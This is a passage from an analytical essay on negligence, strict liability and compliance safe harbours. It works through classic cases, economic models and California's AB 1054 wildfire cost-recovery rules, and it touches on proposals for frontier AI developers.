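# Reasonable-conduct standards and compliance safe harbours for catastrophic harm, from utility wildfires to frontier AI

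## Negligence, strict liability and what a safe harbour changes

A safe harbour is a legal rule that reduces or removes liability for a party that meets stated conditions. The party may have to hold a valid certificate, have an approved safety plan, or prove that it behaved as a reasonable party would have, given what it knew at the time (a reasonable-conduct standard). California applies such a rule to electric utilities whose power lines start wildfires, and legislators have proposed others for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Safe harbours are attractive because a company takes precautions that the public wants and in return faces a smaller or more predictable bill after a disaster. How much the company gains, and at whose expense, depends on what it would otherwise have owed under ordinary accident law.

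In the United States, accident law is mostly tort law, the rules under which an injured person can sue whoever caused the injury. Judges made most of it case by case, and the details differ between states. The person suing (the claimant) seeks damages, which are money for losses such as a burnt house, hospital bills, lost wages and pain. A court can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but this generally requires proof of malice or conscious disregard for a serious danger, not just carelessness. The burden of proof is the task of convincing the court on a disputed point, and whoever carries it loses the point if the evidence is evenly balanced. A claimant in a civil case usually has to show that her version is more likely than not, a much lower standard than in a criminal trial.

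### One fire, two rules

In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case reprinted in Open Casebook's *The Fault Standard*, a farmer built a haystack close to his neighbour's land. Over five weeks people warned him repeatedly that the hay might ignite, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said he would chance it. He made a sort of chimney through it instead. The hay heated up by itself and caught fire, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to two cottages that the neighbour owned. The farmer's counsel argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, and should not be liable for having poor judgment. The judges rejected this argument and held everyone to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence, because a standard based on each person's own judgment would be as variable "as the length of the foot of each individual".

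This is negligence, which is liability that depends on proof that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The farmer lost because he failed to take it. If a more careful farmer had dried his hay properly and checked it every day, but the stack had still caught fire, his neighbour would get nothing under a negligence rule, even though she had lost her cottages too. Strict liability is liability for harm caused, however careful the defendant was, so both farmers would have to pay for the cottages. Only the farmer who chanced it could also face punitive damages. Under either rule, the neighbour would have to prove that the fire came from the haystack and not from another source, such as her own chimney.

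When nobody can establish how careful the defendant was, the burden of proof decides the case. In *Brown v. Kendall*, a Massachusetts case in the same collection, Kendall used a stick to try to separate his dog from Brown's while they were fighting. As he backed away, he raised the stick over his shoulder and hit Brown in the eye. The trial judge told the jury that Kendall had to prove he had taken extraordinary care, unless he had been under some duty to part the dogs. The appeal court ordered a new trial, holding that Brown had to prove Kendall's lack of care and would lose if he could not. This is still the general American rule. It helps any defendant whose conduct is hard to inspect from outside, because the claimant has to reconstruct that conduct from the defendant's own records and witnesses.

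American courts apply strict liability in a fairly short list of situations, including blasting with explosives, keeping wild animals, and selling a product with a manufacturing flaw. California courts also hold utilities to a no-fault rule for property that their equipment burns. Claims about a product's design fall somewhere between strict liability and negligence. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, opens by correcting its author's earlier statement that strict liability covered design defects. According to the correction, influential guidance for judges from 1998 moved such claims to a test that weighs risk against utility, which is much closer to negligence. A lawsuit over how a developer built an AI model might well be a design claim, so the word "strict" in "strict products liability" can mislead.

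### What counts as reasonable

Ordinary prudence is a vague standard. The best-known attempt to make it more precise comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In January 1944 two men working from a tug in New York harbour badly readjusted the lines holding a row of barges, and the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps were on hand and could have kept the barge afloat, but the man in charge of it had left the evening before and nobody noticed the leak, so it sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had itself been careless in leaving the barge unattended, which would reduce what the owner could recover.

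Hand wrote that the owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the gravity L of the injury if it does, and the burden B of adequate precautions. A party that omits a precaution is at fault if B is less than P × L. If restacking the hay costs $500 and removes a 1-in-100 chance of burning cottages worth $300,000, then B is $500 and P × L is $3,000, so the farmer should restack. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, P × L falls to $300 and he may leave the stack alone. Geistfeld (2014), in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes*, specifies that P × L is the risk that the precaution would eliminate, which may be much less than the whole risk of the activity.

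Hand put no figures into the formula. He considered the short January days, the wartime traffic and the constant movement of barges, and concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He did not decide whether someone was also needed at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking. Courts that use the formula mostly use it this loosely, as a reminder of what to weigh.

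Reasonable care is hard to define precisely for rare disasters. Suppose an accident would cause a $10 billion loss. If a precaution removes a one-in-a-million chance of that accident, reasonable care requires spending up to $10,000 on it. If it removes a one-in-ten-thousand chance, the limit is $1 million. When the accident has never happened, nobody has records from which to choose between those probabilities, yet the choice changes the required spending by a factor of a hundred.

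One might expect strict liability to produce more precautions than negligence does. On Hand's arithmetic it often does not. Under negligence the farmer spends $500 on restacking to avoid a liability worth $3,000 on average, and under strict liability he spends the same $500 to save the same $3,000. The difference lies in the fires that reasonable care fails to prevent. Under negligence the neighbour bears those. Under strict liability the farmer does, which gives him a reason to keep fewer haystacks, or to put them somewhere else, or to look for a precaution that no court has yet thought of. (All of this assumes that he can pay and that the neighbour can prove her case.)

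A defendant cannot avoid this arithmetic simply by showing that it followed common practice in its trade. Hand had rejected that defence fifteen years earlier, in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York, and each lost a barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and four other tows had put in at the Delaware Breakwater, their masters uneasy about the weather. The *Montrose* and the *Hooper* went on because the only radio receivers aboard were the masters' private sets, which did not work. Only one line in the business supplied radios to its tugs. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what prudence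 requires. A decent receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and tugs towing half a mile of laden barges had no other way to learn of a coming storm.

The court did not need to go that far, because it found no settled custom about radios. Some tugs had them and some did not. Later courts adopted the broad statement anyway, and industry practice now generally counts only as evidence of reasonable care. This weakens the defence of a company that argues it did what its competitors did. The rule matters most in a young industry, where a handful of firms set the practice that each of them would later cite.

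### Breaking a safety rule and obeying one

Legislatures and agencies also set required precautions in advance, and American courts treat breaking such a rule very differently from obeying it. The standard statement of the law on breach comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "Restatements" are not law but carry great weight with courts. Under section 14 of its *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who violates a statute without excuse is negligent if the legislature designed the statute to guard against that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, a chapter of an open textbook, explains that the legislature has in effect specified the standard of care, and the court borrows it. Section 15 of the Restatement lists the excuses, including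 a reasonable attempt to comply, confusion in the way the authorities presented the requirement to the public, and situations in which obeying would have been more dangerous.

Under Section 16 of the same Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but a court can still find a defendant negligent for omitting a further precaution that a reasonable person would have taken. The section rules out a finding of negligence only where a statute forbids the omitted precaution.

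Geistfeld traces the rule that obeying a safety statute is not a complete defence to *Grand Trunk Railway v. Ives* (1892), a case about a collision at a railway crossing. The railway had taken the precautions the statute prescribed, but the US Supreme Court held that it could still be liable, because neither a legislature nor a commission can settle in advance what ordinary care will require in every case. Congress has written the same principle into its car safety law, in a provision quoted by the Arizona Court of Appeals (2005). Under that provision, a manufacturer that meets a federal vehicle standard can still be liable under common (judge-made) law. In a few places compliance counts for even less. Wittlin reports in *Evidence of Compliance* that in late 2023 Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declared evidence of compliance inadmissible in product liability cases.

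Business groups and some scholars have complained since the 1980s that this is lopsided. They argue that if a court trusts the regulator enough to hold a company liable for breaking a rule, it should also trust the regulator enough to clear a company that followed it. A 1991 American Law Institute study supported this view, arguing that regulators have expertise and look at an activity as a whole, while a jury sees one accident, and that adding liability to regulation can deter useful activity. Opponents reply that the regulatory process has its own flaws.

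Geistfeld argues persuasively that most of the asymmetry is only apparent. Suppose regulators ban open flames near haystacks because they decide that the risk of fire from those flames justifies the ban. A court can accept that judgment and still recognise a second risk, that damp hay heats up by itself. The farmer's duty of care covers both risks, so a farmer who breaks the ban has taken too little care, but one who obeys it may still have done nothing about damp hay. On this account, compliance should be a complete defence only where the regulator has settled the whole safety question, and many safety rules set only a minimum. By the same test, a safe-harbour certificate can sensibly replace a court's judgment only to the extent that the certifier examined the danger that later came about.

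### What compliance can be worth

A legislature can give compliance more legal effect than section 16 allows. Suppose the county inspects haystacks and certifies the safe ones. A farmer with a valid certificate then ignores a smell of scorching hay, his neighbour's cottages burn, and she sues. The table lists the effects a legislature could give the certificate, from weakest to strongest.

| Effect of compliance | What the farmer must show | What the neighbour must show | Likely result |
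|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant evidence | Nothing, though he may offer the certificate | That he lacked reasonable care | She wins if the smell of scorching convinces the jury |
| Rebuttable presumption | That he held a valid certificate | Enough evidence to overcome the presumption of care, and then lack of care | She wins if her evidence is strong enough |
| Affirmative defence | That he held a valid certificate and met any other condition in the statute | Lack of care, and also an exception to the defence, such as intentional harm | She loses, even if she proves that he was careless |
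| Immunity | That her claim belongs to the class that the statute bars | That an exception applies, usually for intentional or reckless conduct | She loses unless she can prove recklessness, often before any trial |

A weak presumption disappears once the other side produces evidence that could support the opposite finding, while a stronger one requires the other side to persuade the court. A weak presumption does little for the defendant in an ordinary negligence suit, because the claimant must prove carelessness anyway. It helps far more where the company would otherwise bear the burden of proof, as a Californian utility does when it asks its regulator to let it charge customers for the costs of a wildfire.

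To establish an affirmative defence, a defendant has to prove something about their own case, such as that a certificate was in force on the day of the fire. An immunity depends on the kind of claim, so a judge can often dismiss the suit before the claimant has seen any of the defendant's records. But a defence that requires only a certificate is close to an immunity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on certifying AI systems, described the bill's affirmative defence as near total immunity, and the bill's author agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption.

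The Consumer Attorneys of California, who opposed that bill, objected to giving compliance more legal effect than relevant evidence. They argued that a company that meets a good standard can already say so in court, and a jury can give that fact the weight it deserves. This objection is persuasive where juries judge well. A company will answer that it wanted certainty from the safe harbour, and that it cannot know beforehand how much weight a jury will give its compliance.

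A cap differs from all four because it limits how much a liable party owes without changing the test for liability. A legislature can therefore attach one to a negligence rule or to strict liability, with or without a compliance condition. If the farmer's liability is capped at $200,000, the neighbour can win her case and still be $100,000 short. Many states cap damages in some kinds of tort case, and maritime law has capped shipowners' liability for far longer, generally at the vessel's value after the accident. The owners of the tugs in both of Hand's cases asked for that limit. In *Carroll Towing* the Second Circuit added that if the tug owner's limited fund ran short, the company that had chartered the tug could not recover its full share and would have to bear the difference itself.

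### Paying the victims and placing the cost

Discussions of safe harbours often conflate whether victims are compensated with whether the company's owners or someone else bears the cost. Victims can be paid in full with other people's money, and owners can lose money even when victims are not fully compensated.

If the farmer has immunity, his neighbour bears all of her $300,000 loss unless she has her own insurance. If he is liable and his insurer pays, she is fully compensated, and the cost falls on the insurer and eventually on other farmers through their premiums. If he is liable, pays her himself and then charges more for his hay, his customers bear some of the cost. If he is liable but owns only $100,000, she is left $200,000 short. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that he cannot pay the full damages he owes and so is not deterred by the part he cannot pay.

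A legislature can therefore reward reasonable conduct at either of two points. It can limit the victim's claim, so that a compliant company owes less or nothing. The objection, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee put it, is that immunity makes injured people "absorb losses for which they are not responsible". Or it can leave the victim's claim alone and let a company that behaved reasonably pass the expense on to its customers or a common fund after it has paid, as California's wildfire rule does.

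The two designs can have the same financial effect on shareholders. A utility that avoids a $300 million claim ends up in the same position as one that pays $300 million and recovers it all from customers. The concern that a safe harbour will make a company less careful therefore applies to both designs, but the concern that it leaves victims unpaid applies only where compliance reduces the victims' own claims.

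## The argument for rewarding compliance, in five premises

A legislature that reduces what a compliant company pays after a disaster needs a reason to think that the public gains something in exchange. Written out in full, the argument for doing so has five premises:

1. The standard names the precautions that matter.
2. Someone can check whether a company complies with it.
3. Victims can trace the harm to its source, so a company outside the safe harbour expects to pay.
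4. Someone able to pay covers the losses that the protected company does not.
5. Without the protection, companies would take less care, or would supply too little of a useful product.

The conclusion that compliance should limit liability depends on all five premises. For the certified haystack, the county's rules have to cover damp hay as well as open flames, and the inspector has to be able to tell damp hay from dry. The neighbour has to be able to show that the fire came from the stack, or the farmer loses nothing by going without a certificate. Somebody with money, such as her insurer or a county fund, has to pay for the cottages. The certificate also has to change what farmers do. If they would dry their hay properly anyway, the certificate only moves the loss from the farmer to someone else.

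Much of the economics behind these premises comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he named four considerations for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for it, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. The first four premises rely on much the same considerations. But Shavell was comparing two ways of controlling risk, and his list does not show that a company should stop being liable once it satisfies the regulator.

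### Firms that cannot pay and victims who do not sue

Liability is a weak deterrent for a judgment-proof company. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that even large firms can be judgment-proof. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and spend too little on safety.

Liability also weakens when victims do not sue. They may not know who harmed them, the harm may take decades to appear, or it may be spread so thinly that no one person finds a lawsuit worthwhile. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a working paper that he published in revised form the next year, put both problems into one expression. A firm that cares only about its average costs chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

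x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the firm spends more, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. The term min(h, y) is whichever of the two is smaller. Society would want the firm to minimise x + p(x) · h instead. The two expressions match if victims always sue and the firm can always pay. Otherwise the firm behaves as if the harm were smaller than it is. A firm with $40 million in assets and an even chance of escaping suit treats a $100 million accident as a $20 million one.

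A regulator can avoid this by requiring the care directly, but Shavell assumes that the regulator knows less than each firm does about the harm that the firm could cause. It therefore has to set one standard for all firms, based on the average firm, so relatively safe firms spend too much on care and dangerous ones spend too little. Checking compliance is also expensive, because a regulator has to inspect firms whether or not anything goes wrong, while a court examines a firm's conduct only after an accident. Shavell (2012) counts this difference in favour of negligence in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*.

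Since each method has a different weakness, Shavell recommends using both in most cases. In his numerical example, firms could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, and the chance of an accident is e^(−x/10), so it falls quickly at first as spending on care rises. A regulator with no help from liability would require each firm to spend $86.12. When firms must meet the standard and also remain liable, the best standard depends on how much of the harm they expect to pay for:

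| Assets and chance of suit | Best standard | Firms that liability does not push above it |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 and 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 and 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

The standard can be as low as $70 in the first case because liability makes all but the safest firms spend more than that. A safe harbour would remove the liability and leave only the standard. On Shavell's numbers, a firm in the first case that could cause $100,000 of harm spends about $89 while it is liable. If spending $70 ended its liability, it would spend only that, and its chance of an accident would be about six and a half times as high. In the last case, the safe harbour would not reduce care, because no firm was doing more than the standard required.

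So a safe harbour reduces care least where liability was already weak. The firms Shavell describes must meet the standard before they can operate, but many safe harbours are voluntary, and a firm that expects to pay little after a disaster has little reason to spend money on joining one.

Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that firms do not. Firms that underestimate the risk take too little care even if they could pay for all the harm, so the regulator should set a higher standard. In the first case above, the best standard rises from $70 to $81 if every firm could cause $10,000 more harm than firms believe on average. The first premise is easiest to defend in this setting, because firms learn from the standard about precautions whose value they had not understood. It is much harder to defend where firms know more than the regulator.

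### When nobody knows what a court will require

Companies often complain less about the size of damages than about not knowing what counts as reasonable care. Richard Craswell and John Calfee found that this uncertainty pushes firms in two directions at once. They analysed it first for a legal audience in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and then formally in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

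Suppose a firm is taking the ideal amount of care, so that spending another $1,000 would reduce average accident losses by $1,000. Its accidents cost others $100,000 a year on average, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that a court would find its care inadequate. Because it expects to pay for only half of the losses, the reduction in accidents is worth $500 to it. This alone would lead it to take too little care. But spending more also makes the firm more likely to win in court. If another $1,000 lowers its chance of losing by one percentage point, it saves a further $1,000, for a total of $1,500, and takes more care than it should. If the standard is so vague that the $1,000 lowers the chance by only a tenth of a point, the further saving is $100. The firm then saves only $600 by spending $1,000, so it takes too little care.

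Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, generalised this result in a working paper that they published in a revised version in 1990. Their firm minimises C(x) + A(x) · R(x), where C is the cost of precaution, A is the average accident loss and R is the chance that a court will find the precaution inadequate. They proved that a firm takes too little care if it is sufficiently uncertain about the legal standard, and too much if it is only slightly uncertain, even when its best guess about the standard is correct on average. Their example of great uncertainty was a new technology, genetic engineering, and their example of slight uncertainty was car accidents. (Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on the published article, treated the claim about too little care as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument for it.)

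This matters for the fifth premise. On this model, a very vague standard makes firms too careless, whereas people who want a safe harbour for a new technology sometimes worry that vague liability will make firms too cautious. Either problem is a reason for a clearer standard, but carelessness suggests requiring more care and excessive caution suggests requiring less.

Kolstad and colleagues favour adding a regulatory minimum where uncertainty leads firms to take too little care. In their model a court never demands less than the minimum, so raising it makes the firm expect a stricter court and take more care. Where firms are already too cautious, a minimum makes the problem worse. The best minimum is generally lower than the ideal level of care, because the threat of liability leads the firm to take the additional care. Such a minimum should not also serve as a safe harbour, for the same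 reason that Shavell's $70 standard should not. A legislature that wants compliance to end liability must set the standard at the full level of care it wants.

Calfee and Craswell show that firms take neither too much care nor too little when they know the standard and it is set at the ideal level. A certificate could make the standard clear. If the only worry is excessive caution, though, courts could change how they calculate damages instead. Under the usual rule, a firm whose care falls just short of the standard owes the whole loss. Calfee and Craswell consider a rule under which it owes only for the extra harm its carelessness caused. That rule removes the incentive to be too cautious but leaves some incentive to be too careless.

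Firms may want clarity even if it would hardly change how they behave. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that a firm loses more from the higher chance of official disapproval than it can gain by adjusting its level of care. This explains why large corporations lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable rules to get clarity. A company's support for a safe harbour is therefore weak evidence that the company would otherwise take less care.

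### One firm and two precautions

Suppose a company with $200 million in assets stores a flammable chemical next to a town. An explosion would cause $2 billion of damage, and without precautions the chance of one is 2% a year. The safety standard lists a containment wall, which costs $2.5 million a year and lowers the chance by one percentage point. The company's engineers also know from unpublished tests that the tank seals fail in cold weather. Replacing them costs $500,000 a year and lowers the chance by half a percentage point. The company should do both, since the wall prevents an average of $20 million of damage a year and the new seals prevent $10 million.

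Assume that the company minimises its average costs, that it pays for precautions out of income and so always has $200 million to lose, and that victims sue whenever the law allows it. A court that finds the company careless awards the whole loss.

Under strict liability, an explosion costs the company $200 million rather than $2 billion. The wall would therefore save it only $2 million a year, less than the wall costs, so the company does not build it. Replacing the seals costs $500,000 and saves $1 million, so the company replaces them.

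Now suppose that anyone who builds the wall is immune. If the company does nothing, it expects to pay $4 million a year, which is 2% of $200 million. If it only replaces the seals, its costs come to $3.5 million. If it builds the wall, it pays $2.5 million and owes nothing after an explosion. It builds the wall and leaves the old seals in place, because replacing them would now save it nothing.

Under negligence, the company builds the wall, because any court would know about a precaution that is in the standard. It ignores the seals if the tests would certainly stay secret. If there is a 50% chance that the victims would obtain the tests and win, ignoring the seals costs the company an average of $1 million a year (half of 1% of $200 million), so it replaces them.

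A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care makes it harder for the victims to win with the same evidence. If their chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, the company expects to lose $800,000 a year by ignoring the seals, so it replaces them. If their chance falls to 10%, it expects to lose only $200,000 and leaves the old seals in place. Replacing the seals saves the company money only if the victims' chance of winning is above 25%.

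| Rule | What the company does | Its average yearly cost | Yearly chance of an explosion | Average yearly damage that victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Seals only | $3.5 million | 1.5% | $27 million |
| Negligence, tests stay secret | Wall only | $2.5 million | 1% | $20 million |
| Negligence, 50% chance of losing over the seals | Both | $3 million | 0.5% | $10 million |
| Immunity for compliance | Wall only | $2.5 million | 1% | $20 million |
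| Presumption, 40% chance of losing over the seals | Both | $3 million | 0.5% | $10 million |
| Presumption, 10% chance of losing over the seals | Wall only | $2.7 million | 1% | $19.8 million |

Compared with strict liability, immunity improves care. The chance of an explosion falls from 1.5% to 1%, even though the company stops replacing the seals. Shavell explains why a firm with limited assets responds this way. Under strict liability, a precaution makes a payment less likely. Under a rule that clears careful firms, the right precaution removes the payment altogether, which can be worth buying even for a firm that could never pay in full. (He assumes that care does not use up the firm's money. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability produces more care than negligence when care does cost money. Taking the cost of the precautions out of the $200 million would not change the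 company's choice under strict liability here, because the sums are too small.)

In this example, immunity is no improvement on a negligence rule. The company would have built the wall anyway, because a court would have held it liable for leaving the wall out. If the tests had a good chance of coming to light, immunity makes things worse by doubling the chance of an explosion. The fifth premise therefore depends heavily on which rule the safe harbour replaces. California's utilities start from a no-fault rule for property damage, so protecting reasonable conduct could plausibly make them more careful. The same gain is harder to see for a company whose victims would already have had to prove negligence.

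The improvement over strict liability also depends on the company being judgment-proof. If it had $2 billion, the wall would save it $20 million a year under strict liability and the seals would save it $10 million, so it would pay for both. Immunity would then add nothing and would remove the company's reason to replace the seals.

The first premise fails here because the standard omits the seals, a precaution that accounts for a third of the avoidable damage. A legislature might respond by requiring companies to disclose any hazard they know about as a condition of protection. That would help only if someone could tell whether a company had disclosed everything, which is a version of the second premise. Under a presumption, victims' lawyers do some of this checking. The 25% threshold shows how good they have to be at it, and they would have to be better if the seals cost more.

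So far the victims have always been able to sue. Suppose instead that they could trace the explosion to the company only 40% of the time. Doing nothing would then cost the company $1.6 million a year on average. Replacing the seals would bring its costs to $1.7 million, and building the wall in return for immunity would cost $2.5 million, so it would take neither precaution. The offer of immunity is unchanged, but the company's expected liability outside the safe harbour is now too low to make joining worthwhile. The third premise therefore matters for care as well as for compensation.

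Victims bear less damage on average under immunity than under strict liability, because explosions are rarer. But if an explosion happens, they would receive $200 million under strict liability, or ten cents for every dollar they lost, and nothing under immunity. Under the fourth premise, a fund or insurer would have to compensate them instead, which means finding $2 billion at once after an explosion that might come once in a century.

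One alternative is to require the company to insure itself for the full $2 billion and leave it strictly liable. Shavell analysed such requirements in 1986 and in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). They improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken care if insurers cannot. In this example, the wall would lower the company's premium by $20 million a year, so the company would build it. It would also tell the insurer about the seals and replace them, saving another $10 million, if the insurer could confirm the replacement. If the insurer could not, the company would build only the wall, as it does under immunity, but the town would be paid in full. On these numbers, compulsory insurance is at least as good as immunity for care and much better for victims, as long as the company can find the cover and stays in business.

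### How much of the risky activity there is

Whether the company should stay in business is a separate question from how carefully it runs the depot. Suppose the depot earns $8 million a year before safety and liability costs. Even with both precautions, which cost $3 million, it would cause an average of $10 million of damage a year, so its total costs, including that damage, would exceed its earnings by $5 million. The insurance requirement would close the depot, but none of the rules in the table would, because the company makes between $4.5 million and $5.5 million under each of them.

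Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, worked out in general why strict liability gives the farmer a reason to keep fewer haystacks and negligence does not. Under negligence, a careful driver deciding whether to make a trip on a whim can ignore the injuries she might still cause pedestrians, because she would not be liable for them. For a taxi firm, the effect works through prices. If its drivers take due care, its fares do not include the cost of the accidents they still cause, and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, the firm would add that cost to its fares, and passengers would take fewer rides.

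Weil (2025) points out in *The case for AI liability* that courts in practice ask whether a driver was drunk or texting, though in theory they could also find the driver negligent for making a pointless trip. He expects them to judge AI developers just as narrowly. A safe harbour usually has the same limitation, because it rewards a company for how it carries out an activity and not for doing less of it. So does direct safety regulation, because a firm that complies does not pay for the harm that remains. Strict liability makes the firm pay for that harm, but only up to what it can afford, which is why the depot with $200 million in assets still stays open.

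The usual reply is that strict liability can discourage activity that does more good than harm, because a company pays for all of the harm it causes but often cannot collect all of the benefits. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* prefers negligence for the most capable AI models partly for this reason. Suppose the chemical in the depot also protects crops across the region, which is worth $10 million a year to farmers who never pay for it. The depot now does $5 million a year more good than harm. A strictly liable company with enough money to pay for the harm would still lose $5 million a year and close the depot, but under negligence it would keep the depot open.

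This argument is good, but it covers only benefits that the company cannot charge for. If the farmers paid for the chemical, the $10 million would already be part of the depot's earnings. A limit on liability is also a poor way to pay for those benefits, because the town next to the depot subsidises farmers elsewhere, and the subsidy grows with the harm the company is likely to do. Of two depots that protect the same crops, the one more likely to explode gains more from immunity. Paying the company directly for protecting crops would avoid this problem, but someone would have to estimate what the protection is worth.

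## How California ties a utility's wildfire costs to reasonable conduct

When a utility's power line burns down a house in California, the utility must compensate the owner even if it did nothing wrong. It then asks a state regulator to let it recover the money from its customers, and the regulator agrees only if the utility acted prudently. In July 2019, a law known as AB 1054 changed the rules for recovering money from customers but kept the utility's liability to owners the same.

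### Liability without fault, recovery only with prudence

The no-fault rule comes from the state constitution, which requires the government to compensate an owner when it takes or damages private property for public use. Normally, a city that wants land for a road condemns it and pays for it. In inverse condemnation, the damage comes first and the owner then sues for compensation. The owner has to prove that the public project caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' analysis *AB 1054* (2019) traces the doctrine to an 1885 case against San Francisco. The rationale is that a whole community benefits from a public project, so one owner should not bear the cost. Courts later applied the doctrine to privately owned utilities, including Southern California Edison in a 1999 case. The doctrine covers only property, so people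 injured by a fire still need an ordinary tort claim.

This rationale assumes that a utility can spread the cost as a government does through taxes. But the California Public Utilities Commission sets a utility's prices, and it may approve only costs that are "just and reasonable". For wildfire costs, the commission used the prudent-manager test, under which the utility had to prove that it ran its equipment as a competent manager would have, given what it knew at the time. This resembles the standard in a negligence case, but with the burden of proof reversed, so shareholders bear the cost if nobody can establish how careful the utility was.

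San Diego Gas & Electric's equipment started three fires in 2007, which led to $2.4 billion in damages and legal fees. Insurance and payments from other companies covered most of that, and shareholders paid about $40 million. The utility asked to charge customers for the remaining $379 million, and in late 2017 the commission refused all of it. Two commissioners agreed with the result but were unhappy with the test and asked the Legislature to act. PG&E's *Kincade and Dixie AB 1054 Wildfire Cost Review and Recovery Proceeding* (2025), testimony for its own later case, quotes their complaint that the test offered only "a binary choice of determining prudency in the aggregate".

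A company that could not show prudence lost less than a sixth of the total cost, which does not look harsh. Investors worried more about the next fire. Wildfires in 2017 and 2018 killed 139 people, and PG&E, the state's largest utility, put the claims against it at $30 billion. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk status, and it sought bankruptcy protection in January 2019. (It was also on criminal probation over a gas pipeline explosion.)

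Customers also had a stake in this, because the commission generally lets a utility recover its borrowing costs and a fair return for shareholders through its rates. The Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications cites an estimate by the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the Legislature, that a fall in credit ratings from A to BB would cost customers of the three largest utilities between $1.5 billion and $2.3 billion a year. In a business without price regulation, investors would bear more of that cost. California therefore had a reason to limit shareholders' losses even if the limit did nothing for safety, but that reason applies mainly to regulated monopolies.

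The Legislature's first, smaller reform was SB 901 in 2018, which gave the commission twelve factors to consider and limited what utilities could lose over the 2017 fires to an amount they could pay without harming customers. It also created a separate expert commission, which recommended in June 2019 that the state replace no-fault liability with negligence. Homeowners would have borne the losses from any fire that a careful utility started. The Legislature instead kept no-fault liability and changed the rules on who bears the cost after victims are paid. Rating agencies had warned of more downgrades unless the state acted by 12 July 2019, and the governor signed the new law, AB 1054, that day.

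### What counts as reasonable conduct

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) set the new standard by rewriting section 451.1 of the Public Utilities Code. The commission must allow a utility to recover its costs if the utility's conduct "related to the ignition" was consistent with what a reasonable utility would have done in good faith, in similar circumstances and with the information it had at the time. Reasonable conduct includes "a spectrum of possible practices, methods, or acts", not just the best available one, as long as they fit the needs of the electrical system, the interests of customers and the requirements of government agencies.

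The reference to a spectrum makes the standard more forgiving than Judge Hand's formula. Suppose inspecting a line every year costs $2 million more than inspecting it every two years and prevents $3 million more in fire damage on average. Under Hand's formula, a utility that chooses the cheaper schedule is at fault, but under section 451.1 the commission could find both schedules reasonable, especially since customers pay for inspections.

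Because the inquiry covers only conduct "related to the ignition", neglecting trees in one county does not stop a utility from recovering the costs of a fire that a sound, well-maintained line started in another. The inquiry also considers only the information available at the time, which protects a utility from hindsight. PG&E relies on this protection for the Kincade fire of October 2019, which started when a cable broke and touched the transmission tower it was attached to. According to PG&E, the cable broke under a solid clamp that hid it from view, and drone photographs taken five months earlier showed no sign of trouble. The cable had once connected a power plant that no longer used the line. A critic could accept PG&E's account of the photographs and still ask why the cable was there. PG&E says it left the cables configured so that the plant could reconnect safely.

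PG&E also argues that the commission should judge a utility by its policies, training and programmes, not by individual workers' mistakes. It cites the economist Debra Aron, who testified for Southern California Edison that no utility can control every decision its workers make. Section 451.1 does not make this distinction. It refers to the corporation's conduct, and a corporation acts through its inspectors as well as its executives. Ordinary tort law makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work partly because they can supervise and train them. On PG&E's reading, if a badly distracted inspector walked past a split pole that later caused a fire, customers would pay as long as the inspection programme was sound.

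### Wind, drought and partial recovery

The same section lets the commission approve costs "in full or in part". The commission can consider factors within and beyond the utility's control that made the costs worse, including humidity, temperature and wind. This addresses the objection of the two commissioners who disliked having to accept or reject all the costs, but the Legislature gave the commission no formula for deciding how much to approve.

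Suppose a utility leaves a worn hook in place for a year after an inspector reports it. The hook fails in a gale and starts a fire that causes $6 billion of damage. On a calm day, the damage would have been $2 billion. The commission could make the utility bear only $2 billion, reasoning that it did not cause the wind. It could also make the utility bear the full $6 billion, because a worn hook is most likely to fail in a gale and a reasonable utility would have replaced it for that reason.

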